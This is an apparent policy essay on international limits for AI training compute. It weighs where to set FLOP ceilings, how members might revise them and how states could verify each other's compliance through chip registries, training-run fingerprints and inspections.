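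Setting the ceiling too high is harder to correct than setting it too low. If it is too low, people lose valuable AI until members raise it. If it is too high, someone may train a system that nobody can contain, and lowering the ceiling afterwards won't help. This is why MIRI favors a low ceiling while the risks are poorly understood. The asymmetry is real but incomplete, because some losses from delay are also permanent, such as the death of a patient whose treatment comes two years late.

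Finally, training methods will improve during the year or two before the treaty takes effect. Even if efficiency only triples each year, a 10^24 run will match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, so much or all of the margin below R1 could be gone before the ceiling applies.

Together these are good reasons for a ceiling well below the frontier, if one accepts MIRI's view of the danger. But they would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well as 10^24. MIRI says it isn't tied to 10^24.

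The number's history also suggests that it wasn't based on an estimate of danger. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that accompanied Miotti's treaty, had already recommended starting at 10^24, partly because the vast majority of AI development needs far less. That is a reason to think the ceiling would do little harm to other work, but not that a model just below it is safe. If 10^24 had been the right level for safety in 2023, threefold yearly progress would have lowered the equivalent level to about 10^23 by late 2025. Experience with larger models might justify keeping the old number, but then its advocates should admit that they have become less cautious.

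### The case against so low a line

According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. Critics can fairly ask why a treaty should forbid training another.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If there were 100 such models, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, the absence of any catastrophe so far would give 95 per cent confidence only that the chance was below about 3 per cent per model, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. No regulator would accept a 3 per cent chance. The better reasons to think these models fairly safe are that people have tested them and used them widely, and that MIRI itself doesn't consider them dangerous in the sense that matters to it. The dispute is mostly about what developers could do with the same computing and better methods. A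 ceiling at 10^25 would be much easier to defend if the treaty's restrictions on research worked, but even 10^24 might be too high if they failed.

A low ceiling would also forbid useful work. A run at the ceiling costs a million dollars, so the limit would affect start-ups and well-funded universities as well as the largest companies. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of its technical body considers safe, and some of these could exceed 10^24. An exception for self-driving cars seems manageable because a driving model does little besides drive. An exception for medicine would be harder to manage because a developer could truthfully describe a large general-purpose model as a medical one if doctors were among its users.

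The penalties make mistakes more serious. Under the draft, members must assume that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and they may use force against such attempts as a last resort. Suppose a laboratory miscounts and exceeds the ceiling by 10 per cent while training a translation model. The European Commission's counting rules tolerate errors of up to 30 per cent. Members would presumably not attack the data centre, but the draft's assumption would give a hostile government a legal argument for force that it shouldn't have.

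Perhaps the most damaging objection is that nobody would sign. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and they repeated this when a conference published the agreement in July 2026. They also list the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks. In response, they propose preparing a text for when leaders become frightened and building up to the full agreement in stages. The second idea is more useful to the Secure Chips Agreement, because members could start with a looser line and tighten it as they gained confidence in one another.

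### A decision example

The choice of a ceiling depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much good the forbidden models would do. Suppose that members must choose one ceiling for the next five years. If p is the chance of a catastrophe under a given ceiling, C is the cost of the catastrophe and F is the value of the benefits forgone, then:

expected cost = p × C + F

All the numbers in the table are invented. The forgone benefits and expected costs are in trillions of dollars.

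| Ceiling in FLOP | Chance of catastrophe | Forgone benefits | Expected cost if C = 10 | If C = 100 | If C = 500 | If C = 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 10^25 | 0.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| 10^26 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 50.8 |
| 10^27 | 4% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 20.2 | 200.2 |

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, 10^27 is the best of the four ceilings. At $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, the best ceiling is 10^26. It falls to 10^25 at $500 trillion and to 10^24 at $5,000 trillion. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still want ceilings a thousandfold apart if one is thinking of a very bad cyberattack and the other of human extinction.

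The best ceiling also depends on the forgone benefits. For the $500 trillion catastrophe, it is 10^25 with the benefits shown, but it falls to 10^24 if the forbidden models would bring only a quarter of those benefits and rises to 10^26 if they would bring four times as much.

The probabilities in the example are assumptions, and the best threshold depends heavily on them. Multiplying every probability by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying the cost of the catastrophe by ten. With a $500 trillion catastrophe, someone who thinks the table's probabilities are ten times too high should choose 10^26, and someone who thinks they are ten times too low should choose 10^24. Experts disagree about the probabilities by much more than these two people do.

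It also cannot determine how large a loss extinction would be. If the loss is infinite, the lowest ceiling is always best, and lowering it further would always be better, until nobody could train anything. One alternative is to cap the acceptable risk without valuing the loss. But the risk budget used earlier, one in 10,000 a year, comes to about 0.05 per cent over five years, and even the lowest ceiling in the table carries twice that risk.

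The table also assumes that everyone signs. Suppose the chance of catastrophe with no ceiling is 10 per cent, and governments have a 10 per cent chance of accepting a ceiling of 10^24 and a 50 per cent chance of accepting 10^26. If a catastrophe would cost $5,000 trillion, proposing 10^24 has an expected cost of about $451 trillion, compared with about $275 trillion for proposing 10^26. In this example the looser ceiling is the better proposal, even though the stricter one would be far better if it were in force. This wouldn't hold if the looser ceiling gave almost no protection, or if governments that had signed it felt they had dealt with the problem.

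### The IAEA's significant quantity

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with figures that experts dispute. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need much less. The IAEA has kept its figures, which still help inspectors decide how much missing material they must be able to detect.

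A treaty doesn't have to wait for the science, since states can use an imperfect number as long as they agree on it. The definition is also sensibly cautious, because it covers an amount if a bomb can't be ruled out, without requiring proof that the amount is enough to make one.

The comparison fails in important ways. A country may own tonnes of plutonium if inspectors can account for it, so a significant quantity is not a ceiling and works more like Belfield's trigger than MIRI's ban. The IAEA also had evidence that AI regulators lack, because several countries had built and tested bombs. Experts started from an amount known to work and argued about how much less a clever designer could use. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so AI regulators have no such starting point, and a rule against every run that might conceivably produce superintelligence could forbid almost anything.

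Plutonium also behaves the same way every year, so better bomb designs can reduce the amount needed only within limits set by physics. Better training methods keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given AI ability, and nobody knows where that will stop. A figure for training compute may therefore be useless after three years, whereas one for plutonium can remain useful for half a century.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a hard numerical limit. It shows that rivals can agree on one, but kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measure only the computation used to train a model. Better training methods could therefore produce more capable models without exceeding a FLOP limit.

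### Who could move the line, and by what rule?

Members will therefore have to revise any threshold they choose, sometimes upwards. Heim and Koessler give several reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless. Society may also get better at coping with the risks, for instance if AI helps people defend computer networks more than it helps criminals attack them. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but it needs to fall no faster than those methods improve, and perhaps more slowly, because the other changes may partly offset them.

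Heim and Koessler also consider whether to raise a threshold when cheaper chips have brought too many small firms above it. They acknowledge that doing so means accepting more risk, so cheaper chips would be a bad reason to raise a ceiling. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must take account of "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this requirement may reflect a misunderstanding, since cheaper computing doesn't change the risk from a run of a given size.

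The simplest rule is to review the threshold regularly. Miotti's treaty would have members meet at least once a year, and it states in advance that dangerous systems will need less computing over time. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, although its technical body can propose changes sooner. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. If training efficiency triples each year, a fixed threshold allows 1.2 times as much effective computing after two months, 3 times after a year and 27 times after three years. A three-year cycle is far too slow for updating the threshold, though it may suit the rest of the treaty.

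An automatic rule would not depend on a meeting. If the ceiling starts at T and members expect efficiency to grow by a factor of g each year, the ceiling after t years is:

T ÷ g^t

If the ceiling T starts at 10^24 FLOP and the formula assumes a yearly efficiency gain g of 3, the ceiling falls to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. If efficiency actually grows tenfold each year, a run at that new ceiling would be equivalent to a first-year run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula would have lowered the ceiling much too slowly. At the threefold rate, the ceiling would reach 10^22 after a little over four years. Monitoring begins at that level in MIRI's draft, so the monitoring threshold would have to fall too.

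Heim and Koessler mention another automatic rule, which ties the threshold to the largest existing model. This works for a trigger that is meant to follow the frontier, but it makes little sense for a ceiling. A ceiling equal to the largest run so far would never move, because nobody could legally exceed it, while one set at ten times the largest run would rise with every record-breaking run.

Members could instead tie changes to the limits to evidence. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, but he doesn't define "compelling". Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits still made sense. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP that could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided would be a clear reason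 to lower them.

Evidence for raising the ceiling is harder to get, because nobody may train above it and members can't see what happens there. They could study larger models from before the treaty, but developers made those with older methods. If abilities can appear suddenly, tests of models just below the ceiling are little help in predicting what larger ones can do. Members would probably have to approve an occasional experimental run, perhaps at three times the ceiling, in a cluster with no internet connection and with assessors from both sides present. MIRI's exception for safety evaluations might allow this. Without an arrangement like this, a ceiling that is too low could stay in place indefinitely.

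### What happens when members disagree?

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council acts only by consensus, so either country can block a change. Scher and colleagues rightly see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it is equally effective against attempts to tighten them. Because a fixed line weakens as methods improve, the limits in effect loosen every month the council leaves them unchanged.

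The draft lets the technical body's Director-General change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Suppose the Director-General lowers the ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP after an alarming test, but the council doesn't approve the change because American and Chinese officials disagree about whether the test was sound. The ceiling would return to 10^24 after 30 days, and a company with 10,000 H100s could then do a run of that size in about three days.

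One default in MIRI's draft treaty has already become more cautious. In an earlier version, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP counted as approved if the agency hadn't replied within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline. In the current version, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, so a run is not approved if they don't reply. Under the rule for changing the ceiling, however, the weaker limit still returns if the council doesn't respond.

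Majority voting could break a deadlock. The earlier version required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for exceptions to the ceiling. Under its *Article III*, a conference of all members elected the council and revised the technical annexes on the council's recommendation. But if a majority outvoted the United States or China on the size of that country's training runs, the country might soon leave the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes revise the threshold, but their recommended provisions include no rule for disagreements between the American and Chinese institutes.

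A safer arrangement would make the ceiling easy to lower and hard to raise. An emergency reduction could stay in force until both governments agreed to reverse it, or the ceiling could fall automatically each year unless both agreed to hold it. Either rule would give more power to an official or a formula, and an overcautious Director-General could do a lot of damage. The council could limit the damage by capping emergency reductions at a factor of three and ending them after a year. That would give the two governments time to repeat the disputed test with assessors both accept, which they probably couldn't finish in 30 days.

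## How could members check that the others comply?

A ceiling protects the members of an agreement only if each can check that the others stay below it. Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and a government declares that no training run on its territory has exceeded it. To believe this, the other members need to know where the country's AI chips are, whether any are missing from the count, what the counted chips did, and whether each declared run used the stated amount of computing.

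Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in a similar way and point out that a violator would target the weakest check. If the four checks had a 95, 90, 90 and 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, a violator who targeted the weakest would have about a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and improving the other three would hardly help.

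| What members must show | Main tools | State of the tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the chips are | Registry, chain of custody, random audits | Need little new technology, but members would have to set them up |
| That no chips are missing | Satellites, intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | In use for other weapons, with uncertain results for AI |
| What the declared chips did | Tamper-evident logs, power meters, network monitors | Mostly designs, though some parts exist |
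| That the declared runs are true | Re-running samples, signed records from the chips | Designs and early versions that a determined state could probably defeat |

### Counting the chips

Belfield would start by giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and recording each transfer from factory to destruction. He thought reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a basic registry. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

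The next step would be a chain of custody, which would make the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappeared. This would give every seller a reason to be careful about buyers. Inspectors would then visit suppliers and data centres to check whether randomly chosen chips were at their registered locations.

Members could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip 8,000 kilometres away would need at least 53 milliseconds. The method works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

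A registry would miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them. It would also miss chips from factories outside the agreement. This gap matters most for China, whose companies are trying to make their own chips. If China joined, its manufacturers would have to report their production too. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that audits of the main suppliers would let Washington and Beijing count the world's chips with confidence, because so few companies make them. This argument is more convincing for future chips than for those that middlemen have already resold.

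### Looking for missing chips

States can search for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission, using satellite images, electricity records and spies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that these methods show roughly what a rival is building, but not reliably what its computers are doing.

MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size would take nine and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the services would have some time to find it.

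Members could also learn about secret runs from staff who report them. If 200 people knew about a run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it (invented figures), there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them did. With five people, the chance would be 5 per cent. A government would choose loyal people and punish informers, so staff decisions about reporting wouldn't really be independent. Even so, a project that needs hundreds of engineers is much harder to keep secret than one that needs a handful.

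### Checking what the declared chips did

Inspectors can't tell what a data centre is for just by finding it, because the same chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer would keep a record of every run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one.

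Inspectors need few samples to detect a very large training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes about a month, or 8 per cent of a year, to complete 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors checked the cluster's records for 36 random moments in the year, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that fell during the run.

But the developer's record might be false. To test it, inspectors would load one saved copy of the weights, repeat the declared training up to the point where the next copy was saved, and compare the result with that copy. The two should match closely, but may not be identical because chips can round numbers in slightly different ways. If the developer had left part of the training out of the record, repeating the declared training from one of the saved copies would not reproduce the next.

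Suppose a record divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal stretches, and 5 per cent are false. Inspectors who re-ran 59 stretches chosen at random would find at least one false stretch about 95 per cent of the time. That would take 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s, so the inspectors would need a substantial cluster of their own. If only one stretch were false, they would miss it more than 99 per cent of the time with the same sample size. They would therefore also want to re-run the stretches in which the weights changed most.

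Shavit's paper presents this as a high-level design. Older chips without the logging feature would limit how small a run the design could detect. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might be able to fake a record that passes the re-running test, and they list better ways to detect such records as an open research problem.

Inspectors could also check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. They would use power meters on the chips to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then compare that with the declared jobs. Other devices could record a sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could check whether it fits the work the developer described. Both kinds of device could be added to existing data centres.

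Meters leave a margin of error, and in a large data centre even a small margin is a lot of computing. If inspectors could account for the work of 100,000 H100s to within 5 per cent (an invented figure), the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained. Over a year, at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could do 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a ceiling of 10^26 but 63 times a ceiling of 10^24.

### Features built into chips

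Some of the most precise evidence could come from the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate listing the code and data used to produce a model. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps secret from the other. For example, a developer could supply its model and a foreign government could supply its tests, and both would see only the result.

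Versions of these features already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced forms of confidential computing, and Britain's AISI has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

Other features would prevent a forbidden run instead of detecting it. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, and chips that would slow down or stop without regular permission. Such chips would give one government some power to switch off another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses that power.

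They doubt that existing chips are secure enough for any of this. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. In 2024, people found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies alone. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a US–China agreement, each country would also have to trust chips designed by the other's companies.

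### How much of this is ready?

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after about five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, which move around and are hard to inspect without revealing military secrets.

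The two suggested systems rely on a neutral data centre, which the rivals would build and guard together. Developers would publish fingerprints of their data, code and models as they worked. They would later bring the originals to the neutral site, where computers would check them against the fingerprints and the rules. Only the results of these checks would leave the site. One system would produce the fingerprints with the confidential-computing features of existing chips, and the other with new devices in the data centre's network.

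Such separate devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas new on-chip features would take several years. The shorter estimate is a best case, and Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network devices at scale.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that states could use together: features on the chips, network monitors, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle check every part of a declaration, so a state that cheated would have to evade all six. As of July 2025, the three technical layers still needed a lot of research, without which states could probably get around them. The other three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

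The verification methods that are ready to use are also less independent than they look, because a loyal staff would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret run, at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. If whistleblowers and interviews always failed together, that chance would drop to 75 per cent.

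The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that other experts' estimates for the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". MIRI relied on a published estimate of two to five years for secure on-chip features, and in 2025 it knew of no significant progress since then. Its draft treaty therefore requires members to gather their chips in declared facilities, where inspectors can watch them. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which suggests that the two governments don't yet have them.

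AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could start checking compliance now by placing inspectors in each other's leading AI laboratories. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' messages, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and examine the equipment. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI tools could search them for signs of a forbidden run.

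This could probably begin sooner than any hardware scheme, and it could check rules that can't be expressed as a number, such as a ban on some kinds of research. It would still depend on the chip count to rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere. The bigger problem is that it would show a rival almost everything a company knows about building AI.

### How the level changes the task

A lower line is harder to check because crossing it takes fewer chips. In the table, the chips run at 40 per cent utilisation. The last two columns show how large a random sample inspectors would need for a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation, assuming they recognise every violation they sample. The first of these columns is for a country that should have 4 million registered chips, and the second is for the records of one cluster of 100,000 chips.

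| Line in FLOP | H100s that would cross it in a year | MIRI's view of finding a cluster of roughly that size | Registered chips to inspect | Moments to check in the cluster's records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | Probably fairly easy | 1,500 | 36 |
| 10^25 | 790 | Unclear | 15,000 | 380 |
| 10^24 | 79 | Possibly quite difficult | 150,000 | 3,800 |

Each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten, the inspectors' work grows about tenfold. Inspecting 1,500 chips is manageable, but 150,000 every year would require a very large inspectorate or reliable remote checks.

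Baker and colleagues limit their findings to activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 10^25 FLOP. Their cautious optimism therefore applies to a threshold of roughly 10^25 FLOP or higher, not to MIRI's ceiling of 10^24.

MIRI's draft requires members to monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22, where its approval rules begin. MIRI describes this speed as realistic but optimistic, because it assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve half their peak speed.

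The limit therefore gives reasonable protection against a forbidden pre-training run in one small cluster. It gives much less against forbidden post-training, because MIRI's ceiling for post-training is 10^23, which sixteen chips could reach in 72 days. It also gives little assurance that people will ask for approval for runs above 10^22, and MIRI accepts that they could reach that level with undeclared chips.

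MIRI says that even finding these clusters is likely to be challenging. It expects the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips, and set the limit at 16 partly because a lower one would be increasingly infeasible. It also wanted to avoid burdening hobbyists, few of whom own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The draft also provides for intelligence gathering, whistleblower protection and inspections of suspected sites, but a cluster of 20 chips would still be hard to find.

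A treaty could instead apply strict checks only to training runs large enough for the checks to work. Members might forbid runs above 10^26 operations, verify that limit internationally, and leave smaller runs to national regulators. Anyone who thinks a run of 10^24 operations could be catastrophic would find this inadequate, but it would still be better than a lower limit that honest members obeyed and others ignored.

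The cluster in the table could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so inspectors who read its records once a month would almost always discover the violation only after the model had been trained. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same cluster about a month, so inspectors who checked every week would have a reasonable chance of interrupting it.

### What inspectors would learn

Governments may refuse a check that works well because it reveals too much. How much it reveals depends partly on the kind of line.

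| Kind of line | What inspectors examine | What else a rival might learn | Could a computer give the verdict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing total | Chip counts, logs and samples of training | How much computing the country has and how it uses it | Yes, if the checks work |
| Capability test | The model itself | What the model does well or badly | Yes, if both sides accept the test |
| Safety case | The laboratory's methods, defences and staff | How to copy its work or break in | Probably not, because it needs judgement |

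Checking how much computing a training run used could expose secrets, because re-running samples of the training requires access to the model's weights and data. But a neutral data centre could keep the weights and data inside and report only whether the run was below the agreed limit. A yes or no is a single bit, while a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so nobody could steal the model through the answers.

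The result of a capability test may itself be sensitive. If a sealed computer reports that an American model exceeds a limit on hacking ability, China learns that the United States probably has a powerful new cyberweapon. A safety case is even harder to check confidentially, because a reviewer has to understand the argument and ask questions about it. A sealed computer could confirm some of the facts, such as whether a cluster is connected to the internet, but not whether the whole case is convincing.

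An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, focuses on this conflict between assurance and secrecy. It considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing and allow monitoring of it, but would not have to stop it. The aim would be to warn each side of what the other was training. Such an agreement would require less of them than a ceiling on computing.

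The article compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed in place and has one obvious use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many legitimate trade secrets. A big AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be put to harmless or dangerous uses. An inspector checking one training run might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which buildings do work for its intelligence agencies.

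War on the Rocks therefore recommends designing the system so that proof of compliance can be separated from everything else. The inspected country should be able to see exactly what data the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they shouldn't have seen.

Better AI makes it harder to show compliance without revealing other information. Software that helps an inspector spot a forbidden run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking reports, especially when they are combined with satellite images and job advertisements. A government also has to consider what future AI might discover in data that a rival stores today. According to the article, nobody knows whether evidence of compliance can be kept separate from other information when dealing with a hostile state.

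Reporting less often would reveal less, but it could delay the discovery of a violation. If a laboratory issued one verdict every three months, a rival would learn little about the pace of its work, but a month-long run that began just after one report could end two months before the next.

AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking. Employees move between companies and talk about their work, spies can bribe them, and state hackers can probably get into the companies' networks. Open inspection would then give away less than it seems to. This argument has some merit, but stealing secrets takes time and may fail, whereas an inspector with access to all the code would get them at once. Whichever country was ahead would also lose more.

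AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases to count warheads. Covers hid the design of those warheads, but inspectors who read a laboratory's code and work records would see much of how its AI systems are designed.

### Lessons from nuclear test bans

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying it would tolerate, rather than the results of technical calculations.

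Scientists couldn't determine how many inspections were enough. In an invented example with 100 doubtful tremors a year, one of them a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding the test and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the number needed would still have been a matter of judgement. The governments also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

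Negotiators of an AI agreement may have to choose between a limit low enough to satisfy the people most worried about danger and one high enough to verify. They could agree on the part they can check and leave the rest for later, as negotiators did with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. That treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which continued for decades.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer parallel because it set a numerical limit. It did not enter into force until December 1990, 16 years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Each country had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic readings, and the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought the American estimates of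 Soviet explosions were too high.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. A 1990 protocol allowed on-site measurements of larger tests. By the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test. A similar delay for AI would be far more damaging, because a threshold set in FLOP can lose much of its meaning within three years.

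The two governments had promised to respect the limit from 1976, long before they could verify it properly. Because nobody can predict the size of an explosion exactly, they also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and would not count as violations. The members of a Secure Chips Agreement could do the same for a run that exceeded its ceiling by a few per cent. They could also run joint trials before signing, in which each side tried to measure a training run whose true size the other knew.
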